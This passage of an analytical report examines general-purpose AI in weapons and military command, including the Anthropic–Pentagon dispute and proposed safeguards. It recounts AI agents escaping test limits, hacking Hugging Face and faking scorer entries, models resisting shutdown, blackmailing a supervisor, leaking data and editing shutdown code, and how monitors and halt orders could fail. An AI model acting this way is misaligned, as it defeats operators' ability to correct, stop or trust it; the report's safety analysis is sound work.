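The two sides disagreed less about weapons than it appeared. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, objected mainly that current models were too unreliable, and accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be necessary for national defence. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department didn't want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, but wouldn't let a company dictate how it made operational decisions. Their main disagreement was whether a contract should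 enforce the limit or whether the law and the department's own policy were enough. The department can rewrite that policy, and was due to do so that year, which makes Anthropic's position easier to understand.

In late February President Trump announced that the federal government would stop using Anthropic's products. The Pentagon cancelled its contract and turned to OpenAI, as Desmarais reports. American forces attacked Iran with the help of Anthropic's tools within hours of the announcement, according to The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026). The Pentagon also labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company sued. A federal judge in California temporarily sided with Anthropic in March, but an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related order in April.

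The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in August, despite the ban, the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, could still use Anthropic's products. The agency was testing whether the company's Mythos model could hack into highly protected foreign networks. One recently departed official said stopping would have amounted to "unilateral disarmament". This is good evidence for the procurement step in the third view's argument, since the government found it hard to give up a model it had officially banned. The testing also points to a possible offensive use of a general-purpose model, though against computers rather than people.

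OpenAI defended its own agreement partly by saying that its models would run only in the cloud and not on "edge" devices such as drones, where someone might use them to power autonomous weapons. Given the figures for memory and power, this does restrict what a drone can do by itself, but a model in the cloud can still choose a drone's target and send it there. According to Ross Andersen's reporting in The Atlantic, Anthropic had considered a similar limit and found it inadequate, because networks can now connect drones on the battlefield to distant data centres. Anthropic seems to have been right, since Scout AI's largest model, which directed the drones that destroyed the truck, can also run in the cloud.

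### Evidence that would settle the question

One measure of how far general models control the use of force is how often an attack would have gone differently if the model had given a different answer. A count of weapons with AI on board would be a poor substitute, because it would include the Zaporizhzhia drone, whose software could recognise a few kinds of object, and leave out the chatbot that misidentified the ship's cargo.

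Armed forces could estimate how much officers judge a model's proposed targets for themselves. During an exercise, a command could add 100 false targets to the proposals its staff review, each with an error that a careful officer should notice. Officers who caught 95 would be exercising real judgement, but if they caught only five, the model would in practice be choosing the targets, even though a person approved every one. Records from real operations would also help, especially how long officers spent on each proposal and how many they rejected, though a low rejection rate alone could mean either careless staff or an accurate model.

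Investigators could normally tell from the files on a captured drone whether it carried an image network or a language model, because an image network takes up a few megabytes and even a small language model takes up several gigabytes. Ukrainian investigators could examine the Zaporizhzhia module because Russia hadn't encrypted it, but later drones may be harder to read. If a drone has an antenna, its files also won't show who or what it was communicating with.

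Contracts and software permissions would fill some of that gap, because they could show whether a general model can send commands directly to a drone or a ship's combat system, or can only write text for a person to read. Governments could let legislators or outside auditors confirm this without publishing the details.

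## Whether AI agents act against their operators

Arming general-purpose AI makes an AI takeover easier only if some of the armed systems pursue aims that their operators reject. The most famous story of a military AI doing this describes an event that never happened. There is now evidence that AI agents sometimes defy their operators, but it comes from computer networks and experiments, and none of it involves weapons.

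### The drone that killed its operator

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a London conference about a simulated drone. As PolitiFact retells it, the drone's task was to destroy surface-to-air missile sites, and a person had the final say over each attack. Training had rewarded the drone for destroying sites, so when the operator refused permission, it attacked the operator. After further training not to attack the operator, it attacked the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

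The Air Force denied running any such simulation, according to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023). Hamilton admitted he misspoke and called the story a "thought experiment" from outside the military, but still considered the outcome plausible. A thought experiment reflects what its author expects a drone to do, so the story isn't evidence of how a real one would behave.

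The drone scenario does illustrate a difficulty in designing rewards. Suppose the drone earns 10 points for each site it destroys, there are ten sites, and the operator would refuse permission for four of them. Obeying earns 60 points, while killing the operator first earns 100. With a 30-point penalty for killing the operator, the drone would still earn 70 by doing so. A 50-point penalty would reduce that to 50, less than it earns by obeying, but the drone could still earn the full 100 by destroying the tower, which carries no penalty. A large enough penalty rules out one way around the operator but gives the drone no reason to respect a refusal.

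### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke through limits their operators had set. The company was testing them on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tests in which an agent has to break into a piece of software in a prescribed way and bring back a hidden answer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran with fewer safeguards than the company's public products. They had no permission to use the internet or contact each other, but found ways to do both. They then broke into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models and data, and into parts of OpenAI's own research network.

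Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), three outside researchers, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and written reasoning. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so only a small minority found the board. But while the attack was growing, 533 agents were active on the board, and more than 90% of them took part in the attack.

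The agents did limited damage. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Inside OpenAI, they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for a security monitoring tool.

The agents did all this mainly to cheat on the test. There were 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board during the attack. The agents had found a shortcut to the hidden answers, but they believed that an automated scorer would reject answers found that way, and they hoped to learn on Hugging Face how the scorer worked. In fact, OpenAI's scorer didn't check how an agent had found its answer, so they could have passed without attacking anyone.

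Many of the agents recognised that they were exceeding their instructions. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that only a handful considered alerting OpenAI, and none did. Others refused to join in, and some tried to stop the group from copying private data. Wijk and colleagues also found that about 7% of the agents whose records they studied had faked some of the entries. The fakes they found were small trials, and the agents' reasoning suggested they wanted to fool the scorer, not people.

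Wijk and colleagues had far too much material for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to analyse it. About 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of that model. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but couldn't rule them out.

### Serving the task or a separate aim

Some experts deny that the agents rebelled. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, the computer security researcher Alan Woodward argues that they cheated to do what OpenAI had asked and had not "gone rogue". OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* likewise treats the attack as an unintended result of the agents' attempts to solve the tests.

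That is a fair account of how the attack began, but it is less reassuring than it sounds. Hamilton's hypothetical drone was also trying to do its assigned task. A system that is only pursuing its task can still be dangerous if it treats its operators' limits as obstacles and can get past them.

Some agents also drifted from their tasks and gathered passwords and access that might be useful to the group later, as the instrumental convergence thesis predicts. But others gave up their own chance of passing, or crashed their own runs, to get information for the rest. An agent that cared most about its own survival would not have done that, so the incident supports the fear of power-seeking more than the fear of self-preservation.

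The best candidate for an agent with an aim separate from its operators' is a smaller case, described in Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment*. ROME, an agent trained on more than a million examples of multi-step work, got out of its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. Its jobs were things like planning a trip or operating a program, and mining wouldn't help with those. But one episode isn't enough to tell whether ROME was after money or had picked up a habit that its training happened to reward.

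More than one company's models have shown these faults. Axios also reports that Anthropic and Meta have both said their models hacked real systems during pre-release tests.

### A shelved model and worried employees

Two months after the attack, OpenAI found less dramatic faults in a model it had planned to release in October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without help, but less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It was also worse than its predecessor at asking permission before going ahead, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that OpenAI had confirmed the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

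OpenAI caught the problem in testing, before releasing the model to the public. But the case shows that a more capable model can be less obedient than the one before it. This would matter a great deal in a weapon, because an officer needs to know what the system has done and needs it to wait for permission.

Unreleased models may be harder to manage. Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. Reportedly, many employees at the two companies no longer believe that their strongest internal models can be safely released, and those models have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees think the problem is fixable, while others want training to stop.

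These people have seen evidence that outsiders haven't, which is a good reason to take them seriously. But the public has only their opinions, not the test results behind them, and worried employees are probably more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter.

### Experiments on shutdown

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, whose results Thorstad reports, tested whether 13 models would accept being shut down. They gave each model a series of maths problems to solve one at a time. Partway through, a message warned that asking for the next problem would shut the model down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it managed to keep answering problems anyway. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

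Those figures come from trials in which nobody had told the models to allow the shutdown. When the researchers did tell them, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance was still 67% when it was told to comply even if it couldn't finish its task, but fell to 2% when the instruction put shutdown above "literally any other instruction".

A Google DeepMind team then investigated the cause. Its paper, *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, concludes from the reasoning of the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro that the model was trying to finish what it took to be its main job. Resistance disappeared when the instructions clearly gave shutdown priority. According to Thorstad, it also disappeared when the team told models that they were about to be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. A model that wanted to survive should have resisted harder.

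Thorstad compares this with a dog that wants to eat something disgusting but drops it when told to, because it also wants to obey. Most of the models likewise seem to have preferred to finish their work but would stop when clearly asked. That is encouraging, although an army would want a rate lower than 2%, at which a system would ignore about 20 of every 1,000 orders to call off an attack.

Other experiments, by Anthropic, produced behaviour that looks much more like self-preservation. Researchers gave Claude 4 access to fictional emails, which revealed that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. The model threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Lawfare reports that in another test, set in a fictional company, models had goals that conflicted with the company's and a chance to leak its information. Claude Sonnet 3.7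 leaked it 4% of the time and GPT-4o 6%, while several others leaked it 99% or 100% of the time.

The same researchers also tested whether models would let a person die. They gave models control of a company's emergency alerts in a scenario where a fictional executive was trapped in a server room, and some models cancelled the alert that would have called for help. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to a machine killing someone who stood in its way, but the researchers designed the scenario to encourage that choice, and the models may have responded as if it were fiction. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may not behave the same way. Rates of leaking varied widely between models, which suggests that such behaviour depends heavily on how developers train them.

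### From computers to weapons

These results alone do not show that armed machines would act against their operators. In *It's Time to Rein in Lethal AI Drones* (2026), Rebecca Gordon moves from the Hugging Face attack to armed agents that escape their armies' constraints, and says that this is already happening in Ukraine. Her example is the Zaporizhzhia drone, but that was a narrow weapon doing what its operators had set it to do.

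A general-purpose model in command of weapons would be a closer match, and the Hugging Face attack suggests that such a model might cheat when given orders it can't carry out. The agents in that attack cheated most when their tasks were impossible, and armies often ask for things that can't be done. A model told to find ten missile launchers in an area that contains six might label four lorries as launchers, or it might report targets as destroyed when they weren't. False reports like these could get people killed, but they wouldn't bring the model closer to power.

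OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another agent posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as authorisation and ran the code. In a network of military agents, one agent could similarly mistake another's message for permission to fire.

There is also some evidence of restraint. Axios mentions an agent that kept using its stolen access but refused to delete or restart Hugging Face's systems because of "huge ethical risks". Breaking into a company to pass a test is also much less extreme than killing an officer to finish a mission, and Wijk and colleagues didn't investigate whether the agents would have done anything worse.

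Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* tested whether a language model controlling a robot behaves like one working on a computer. The model controlled a robot dog patrolling a room and could see through the dog's camera. A large red button in the room would shut the dog down. In 3 of 10 trials with the real robot and 52 of 100 in simulation, the model saw a person press the button and then acted to prevent the shutdown.

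The lower figure for the real robot could be due to chance, so it doesn't show that a physical body makes models more obedient. If the true rate were 52%, ten trials would still produce three or fewer cases of resistance about one time in seven. Explicit instructions to allow the shutdown made resistance rarer but didn't eliminate it in simulation.

How the robot dog resisted shutdown may matter more than how often it did. The model resisted partly by rewriting the code that handled the shutdown, which relies more on programming skill than on skill at controlling a robot. It could do this because its designers had left that code where the model could edit it. Weapon makers could put the off switch where the model can't change it, though the agents at OpenAI also got into systems that their operators had tried to close off.

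A model's safeguards may be less reliable once it controls a machine. Barez and colleagues used only text to get AI-controlled robots to do hazardous things, but in that case the harmful intent came from people.

### Whether current systems could escape for good

An agent can break out of a test without causing a loss of control in the strict sense. In February 2026, the International AI Safety Report judged that current systems lacked the abilities to cause one, although they were improving at relevant skills such as working autonomously.

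Experts grew more worried over the summer. In July, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) published a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It described behaviour that undermines human control as a major problem for safety testing and an early warning of loss of control. In August, OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" and accepted that today's models make loss-of-control incidents possible. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) said that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments.

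The February judgement now looks somewhat dated, since it came before agents had shown that they could work together in their hundreds and break into other companies. But people did regain control, as Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July and OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July, after a security alert. The agents depended on OpenAI's computers to run, and there is no public sign that they copied their own model anywhere else. For people to lose the ability to stop an agent, it would first have to copy its model elsewhere and keep the copies running and hidden. None of these assessments concludes that a current system could do all of this.

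### Tests that would tell more

The Hugging Face investigators didn't study how training had produced the agents' behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR, the testing organisation where two of the investigators work, wants future investigations to establish this and to find out whether an agent would have gone further in other circumstances. The right fix depends on the cause. If impossible tasks taught the agents to cheat, developers could reward them for recognising such tasks and stopping, which OpenAI has begun to do.

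Researchers could test whether a general-purpose model obeys its operator by putting it in charge of simulated drones and having the operator call off an attack partway through. They could word the order clearly in some trials and vaguely in others, and sometimes have a second agent urge the model to continue. A model that ignored only the vague orders would need better instructions, but following the second agent over the operator would be a more serious fault.

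The researchers could change the test slightly by letting the model finish its mission before they announce the shutdown. This would help show whether the model has a separate aim, because a model that had resisted only to finish the mission would no longer have a reason to resist. If it still resisted, or used its idle time to look for passwords and money, that would be much better evidence of a separate aim than anything published so far.

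Such tests need far more trials than the robot dog had. If a model never resisted in ten trials, its true rate of resistance could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that a model resists less than one time in 1,000, researchers would need about 3,000 trials with no resistance.

Even then, the model might have recognised the simulation and behaved better than it would in a war. Bengio and colleagues say that one of the most urgent research needs is for tests that still work on models that can recognise them. One partial check is to compare the model's behaviour in trials where its written reasoning mentions being tested with its behaviour in the other trials. If the model obeyed much more often when it suspected a test, 3,000 clean trials would be poor evidence of how it would behave with real weapons.

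## Whether people could still stop an armed AI system

An AI system that disobeys can do only limited harm if people can stop it quickly. Their ability to do so depends heavily on how the system is connected to the people in charge.

| Case | Who can stop it, and how | Time needed | What defeats the attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gun on a crewed ship | The operator, with the override or stand-by setting; other sailors, by cutting the power | About 2 seconds for an alert operator, perhaps a minute to cut the power | Speed, an empty console, misplaced trust |
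| Drone out of radio contact | Nobody by command; its makers and operators can set limits before launch, and people near the target may shoot it down | No recall is possible; a preset timer acts when it runs out | Jamming, or a badly chosen limit |
| Large force under one AI command network | Commanders, by ordering a halt; technicians, by cutting links or power; ground crews, by refusing to load weapons | Seconds to cut a link, but minutes or days to notice the problem | False reports, misplaced trust, no independent channel |

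### A gun with its crew nearby

A Phalanx operator can override the gun in time to prevent a second burst, but not fast enough to interrupt a short first one. Bursts of 60 or 100 rounds last 0.8 or 1.3 seconds, and even an alert operator may need two seconds to see a mistake and react. In continuous fire, the gun would shoot 150 rounds in those two seconds, and the operator could stop it with the other 1,400 still in the drum.

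Cutting the power takes longer because someone has to reach the switch, and by then the gun may have fired every round in its drum. But it keeps the gun from firing after a reload, and it works even if the program doesn't respond to any command from the panel. This makes it an *independent channel*, a way to observe or stop a machine without relying on its software.

The crew also has to use these controls, and on the Cheng Kung nobody was at the panel. An operator who assumes the gun is working correctly may wait too long for proof that it isn't.

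### A drone out of contact

Suppose a drone flies at 100 km/h towards a group of vehicles 20 km away, and jamming cuts its radio link halfway there. It will fly for another six minutes. If an ambulance joins the vehicles in that time, the operator can't call the drone back. The Zaporizhzhia drones had no antennas, so their operators couldn't recall them at any point after launch.

Armies want autonomy most where radio links fail, and Americans for Responsible Innovation point out that a human fail-safe is "structurally absent" there. The target may also change while the weapons are on their way. In an example from Just Security, a swarm is sent to attack a tank formation that a scout saw 20 minutes earlier. If the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives, it is unclear whether the original order allows the drones to hunt them one by one.

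The people who launch such a drone can control it only through limits they set beforehand. A geographic boundary works only if the drone can determine its position, so jamming its satellite navigation could defeat the boundary. A timer needs only a clock, and a separate timer that disarmed the warhead after 15 minutes would work whatever the targeting software did, much as a mechanical firing cutout does on a ship. It wouldn't prevent a wrong attack before then.

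Designers could also make the drone turn back when it loses contact. But then an enemy could use a jammer to send a whole fleet home, so armies in a serious war will probably leave that rule out.

A one-way drone carries one warhead, and its flight ends when its battery runs out. The harm could be much greater if an army launched 1,000 drones with the same faulty target profile, because nobody could recall any of them. But that would not be a loss of control in the strict sense, because people could still choose not to launch more.

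### A force under one command network

No army is known to have put a large force under a single AI system. If one did, the hardest part of stopping the system would probably be finding out that something was wrong.

Suppose an armed AI system directs 1,000 drones and starts sending them against friendly troops. If officers need three minutes to recognise the problem and two more to agree on a shutdown, any drone that started within 8 km of its target will already have hit it. A technician could then cut the network link in seconds, but that wouldn't recall the drones still in the air, which would be out of contact with their targets already assigned. To recall them, the officers would have to send an order before cutting the link, or the drones would need a built-in rule to turn back when they lose contact.

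Three minutes is also optimistic, because the officers may get their picture of the battle from the same network. In the Tornado and Gettysburg shootdowns, the human check failed because it relied on the same wrong information as the machine. A hacked or misaligned system could supply wrong information on purpose, and it could block the halt order if that order also passed through the network. Officers would therefore need separate sensors to check what was happening and a separate radio to send the halt order.

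People would also need time to think. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation contrasts Stanislav Petrov, who had one alarm to weigh in 1983, with an operator who has to approve a thousand targets in a day. In a 12-hour shift, that operator would have about 43 seconds for each target.

As a last resort, ground crews who learned that something was wrong could refuse to load or refuel the drones.

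### How automation removes separate judgement

Many people inside a human army can stop it. *Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026) describes an army as a network that breaks large orders into smaller ones. An order to take an island becomes thousands of instructions to steer ships, prepare landing craft and fire at particular targets. Soldiers normally obey, but they can question an order that doesn't fit what they see, delay a reckless one, or refuse one that is clearly unlawful.

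Automation removes the people who might resist an order, one layer at a time. Under the American "loyal wingman" approach, one crewed aircraft directs a handful of drones in place of human wingmen who might have hesitated. Next, a lead drone could receive a general order, such as suppressing the air defences in an area, and divide the work among a swarm. In the extreme case, one person or program would direct a fully automated force, and anyone who took over that role would control the whole force.

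The danger grows well before that point. Suppose a plotter wants to turn half of a force of 1,000 drones against the government. If each drone has its own pilot, the plotter needs 500 pilots. If each pilot directs five drones, the plotter needs 100. If each lead drone directs 50 drones, the plotter has to compromise ten lead drones. If one network directs the whole force, the plotter has to compromise only that network.

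Torges identifies three threats that could exploit such concentration: outside hackers, insiders staging a coup, and misaligned AI systems. Since the weakness is the same for all three, a government can address it without first deciding which threat is most likely.

Torges expects this concentration to emerge as a by-product of armies seeking more capability at lower cost and rivals feeling forced to keep up. American drone operations are already becoming more centralised. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported in September that a new command would bring them together, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) described the follow-up in December. The command is an organisation of people, not an AI network, so it isn't a single point of failure in Torges's sense. It could become more like one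 if its units came to depend on the same command software.

### Three safeguards from nuclear command

Nuclear-armed states have long faced a similar problem, because a few people control overwhelming force. Torges draws three kinds of safeguard from their experience.

*Integrity of command* means that weapons act only on genuine orders. A commander's computer can calculate a code from each order's text and a secret key, then send the code with the order. The weapon checks the code and rejects the order if anyone has forged or altered it. This would stop a hacker who could send messages but didn't have the key. It would also stop a misaligned system from giving orders outside its authority. But if the army had given that system a key so that it could direct drones, its harmful orders would pass the check.

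*Containment* limits how much of the force anyone can reach by compromising one part of it. An army could divide 1,000 drones among ten separate networks. If each network had an independent 1% chance of being compromised in a year, the chance of losing at least one would be nearly 10%, but the chance of losing six or more would be less than one in a billion. If all the drones shared one network with the same 1% risk, the chance of losing the whole force would be 1%. Containment makes small losses more likely but very large ones much less likely. It works only if the networks are independent, so Torges also warns against any vulnerability they all share. Dividing the drones would offer little protection if all ten networks ran the same misaligned model.

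*Soundness of command* is a check on the orders themselves, even genuine ones. An army could require a second person to agree before committing the whole force, or let lower units refuse orders on narrow grounds such as illegality. This is the main protection against a coup by the person at the top, whose orders would carry the right codes.

Commanders have good reason to adopt integrity and containment, both of which keep other people and faulty machines from taking control of their forces. They have reason to resist soundness, which lets someone else overrule them, and it usually can't be installed without their agreement.

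American nuclear practice fits this account. Rules prevent any one officer in a launch crew from firing a missile alone, but the president can order a launch without anyone's agreement. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* quotes the official definition of nuclear command, which describes it as an exercise of the president's authority. Self-interest may not be the only reason presidents have this power, since some scenarios leave them only minutes to decide. But the same article notes that leaders may have days or weeks in other scenarios, and they probably would for most decisions to send out a large drone force. The delay from requiring a second approval would then matter little.

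Torges may be too optimistic about commanders' interest in containment. A general who wants 1,000 drones to attack together may not want to coordinate ten networks, especially if a rival has to coordinate only one.

### Measuring control during a mission

Torges's safeguards limit who can give orders, but an AI agent may also mishandle a proper order. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) lists six ways this could happen and proposes a measure for each.

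| Failure | What goes wrong | Proposed measure |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretive divergence | The agent understands an order differently from the officer who gave it | How closely its interpretations match the intended ones |
| Correction absorption | The agent accepts a correction but carries on much as before | The actual change in behaviour divided by the intended change |
| Belief resistance | The agent trusts its own evidence over the operator's judgement | The largest gap between its confidence and the operator's on any assessment |
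| Commitment irreversibility | Many small actions add up to something nobody can undo | A budget for irreversible actions; when it runs out, the agent must ask permission |
| State divergence | The operator's idea of what the agent is doing goes out of date | The time since its last update |
| Cascade severance | Agents react defensively to each other until operators lose the group | The share of agents that still respond and behave consistently |

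Each of the six measures gives a score between 0 and 1, and the lowest is the overall "control quality" score. Above 0.8, the mission continues normally. Below 0.6, the agents may take only reversible actions, which would presumably rule out firing. Below 0.2, they must stop acting on their own and follow a preset safe routine. Software that the agents can't change enforces these restrictions.

Sahoo illustrates the scheme with a hypothetical mission, not an experiment. Eight surveillance drones watch a river crossing. After 23 minutes, an enemy feeds them false sensor data. Three of them start to believe that an important target is nearby, and the score falls from 0.92 to 0.64. The commander tells them to ignore the target. One drone acknowledges the order but shifts only 40% of its sensor time away from it, and the score drops to 0.58. The commander then resets that drone's beliefs, and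 by minute 45 the score is back to 0.86.

That recovery conflicts with Sahoo's formulas. By minute 28, the drones' remaining budget for irreversible actions has fallen to 0.71 of its original size. It can't grow back, so the overall score can't rise above 0.71 unless the commander increases the budget. To reach 0.86, the commander would have to more than double the original budget, and Sahoo mentions no increase. The mistake is easy to fix, but it suggests that armies should test the scheme before relying on it.

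Losing contact causes a more serious difficulty. A drone that stays out of contact long enough scores zero for its updates, and therefore zero overall, so it would have to stop acting autonomously. That would be safe, but it would rule out the drones that armies build to work without a radio link.

Deception would also be hard to detect. Sahoo suggests sending agents small, harmless corrections during a mission to see whether they respond. This could reveal an agent that had become confused or resistant to correction, but a misaligned agent that understood its situation could obey every small correction and ignore only a critical one. It could also misreport its confidence and hide any belief that conflicted with the operator's.

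### What the American directive requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires designers to make sure that the people who command and operate a weapon can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to its use of force. It doesn't require a person to approve each shot. Just Security notes that "appropriate" has no agreed definition, and that American diplomats defended the vagueness in 2016 by saying that the right level depends on the circumstances. Human Rights Watch saw the 2023 revision as a missed chance to make the policy clearer.

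The rules on ending an attack are more specific. A weapon must finish its attack within a time and area that fit what its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from the operator. A drone out of contact can't get that input, so it has to stop, which in practice requires something like a built-in timer or boundary. Operators must also have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A supervised weapon must let them end an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". With a gun that fires as fast as Phalanx, whether they can stop it in time depends largely on what is in its line of fire.

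Testers must try the weapons in realistic conditions, including against an enemy that adapts, and look for unexpected behaviour. After a software change, they must check that important safety features still work. Deep cuts to the Pentagon's testing office in 2025 cast doubt on how well they can do this.

Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again from three before the armed forces start using them. Supervised weapons that defend crewed ships or bases against sudden or massed attacks are exempt if they target equipment, not people. This exemption covers Phalanx. Supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels are also exempt. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review when the military need is urgent, but testing is still required.

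The update ordered in June 2026 was due by about 3 September but doesn't appear to have come out, so the 2023 text presumably still applies.

The directive mainly addresses accidents. It aims to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", and its list of their causes, like the list in the 2012 version, doesn't include a system with aims of its own. Several of its requirements would help against loss of control. Designers must protect weapons against tampering, and the department's AI principles call for the ability to switch off a system that shows unintended behaviour. But the directive doesn't require an off switch that the AI system can't reach, and it doesn't limit how much of the military one system may direct.

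It also excludes cyber capabilities and systems that aren't weapons, so it doesn't cover a military agent that hacks power grids and most likely doesn't cover a language model that drafts target lists. AI agents that plan and carry out several steps are the systems most relevant to a takeover, and Just Security considers it unclear where they would fit.

IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* warns that decision support tools can lead to wrong targets or unintended escalation even when a person is formally in control. It calls for purchasing standards that cover how reliable the tools are and how easily people can monitor them. *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) raises a related concern that the goals of agents in battle-management software could become corrupted through interactions nobody programmed. The directive requires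 testers to look for such behaviour in weapons, so extending that duty to command software would be a fairly small step.

### What the United Nations talks produced

By November 2026, more than ten years of United Nations talks had produced no binding rules on autonomous weapons. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that already restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. The members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

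At a conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November, a majority wanted to negotiate a binding agreement by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the draft was weakened during the last night. At about two in the morning, it still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had been replaced with "elaborate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

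An expert group will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and governments will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the United States preferred voluntary standards and Russia argued that existing law was enough. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported binding rules or were open to negotiating them. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called the result a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Løvold thinks governments that want rules will have to pursue them elsewhere. That seems likely if they want binding rules soon, though a treaty without Russia and the United States wouldn't restrain either country.

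Even a strong agreement might not cover AI used in military headquarters. In Gulf News' *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?* (2026), the security researcher Jean-Marc Rickli calls the agenda of the Geneva talks "very narrow" because it leaves out much of the AI that helps choose targets. The talks centre on whether weapons can obey the laws of war and how much control people keep over attacks. Rules on those subjects could reduce accidents and unlawful killing, but they would affect loss of control only indirectly, for instance if they required that a person be able to halt an attack.

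### What exercises and audits would show

Armed forces would not need new rules to test how well they can stop these systems. In an unannounced exercise, a team could make a simulated command network attack friendly units while its screens showed a normal mission. Observers would time how long officers took to notice the attack, decide what to do and halt the force. A stop button that worked in one second would be little use if the officers noticed the attack only when the organisers told them.

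The same exercise should block the network's own communications so that the officers have to use their backup channel. It should also include drones that have already received targets, to measure how many turn back. For a ship's gun, a simpler drill could present a friendly aircraft on a threatening course and count how many simulated rounds the gun fires before the operator stops it.

A longer exercise could test for passive loss of control. A headquarters could switch off its AI systems for two days and try to keep working without them. If the staff could no longer plan attacks or move supplies, commanders would hesitate to switch the systems off in a real war, even if they had good reason to distrust them.

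Auditors could look for weaknesses that don't show up in a drill. They could list every person and system that can send orders to weapons, and work out the smallest number of them that together control half the force. They could also check whether any AI system can edit its own shutdown code, as the model controlling the robot dog did, or holds the keys that authenticate orders. NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* urges every nuclear-armed state to carry out safety reviews that take AI into account, and these could serve as a model for the audits.

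Halt orders that depend on the model's cooperation need separate tests from those that don't. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* describes simulations with twelve models, including GPT-4o and o1, in which some launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's commands. Those models are now old, and newer ones may behave better, but a model that recognised an exercise might obey only until it ended. It couldn't fake the result if a technician cut its power and observers used their own instruments to confirm that the weapons had stopped.
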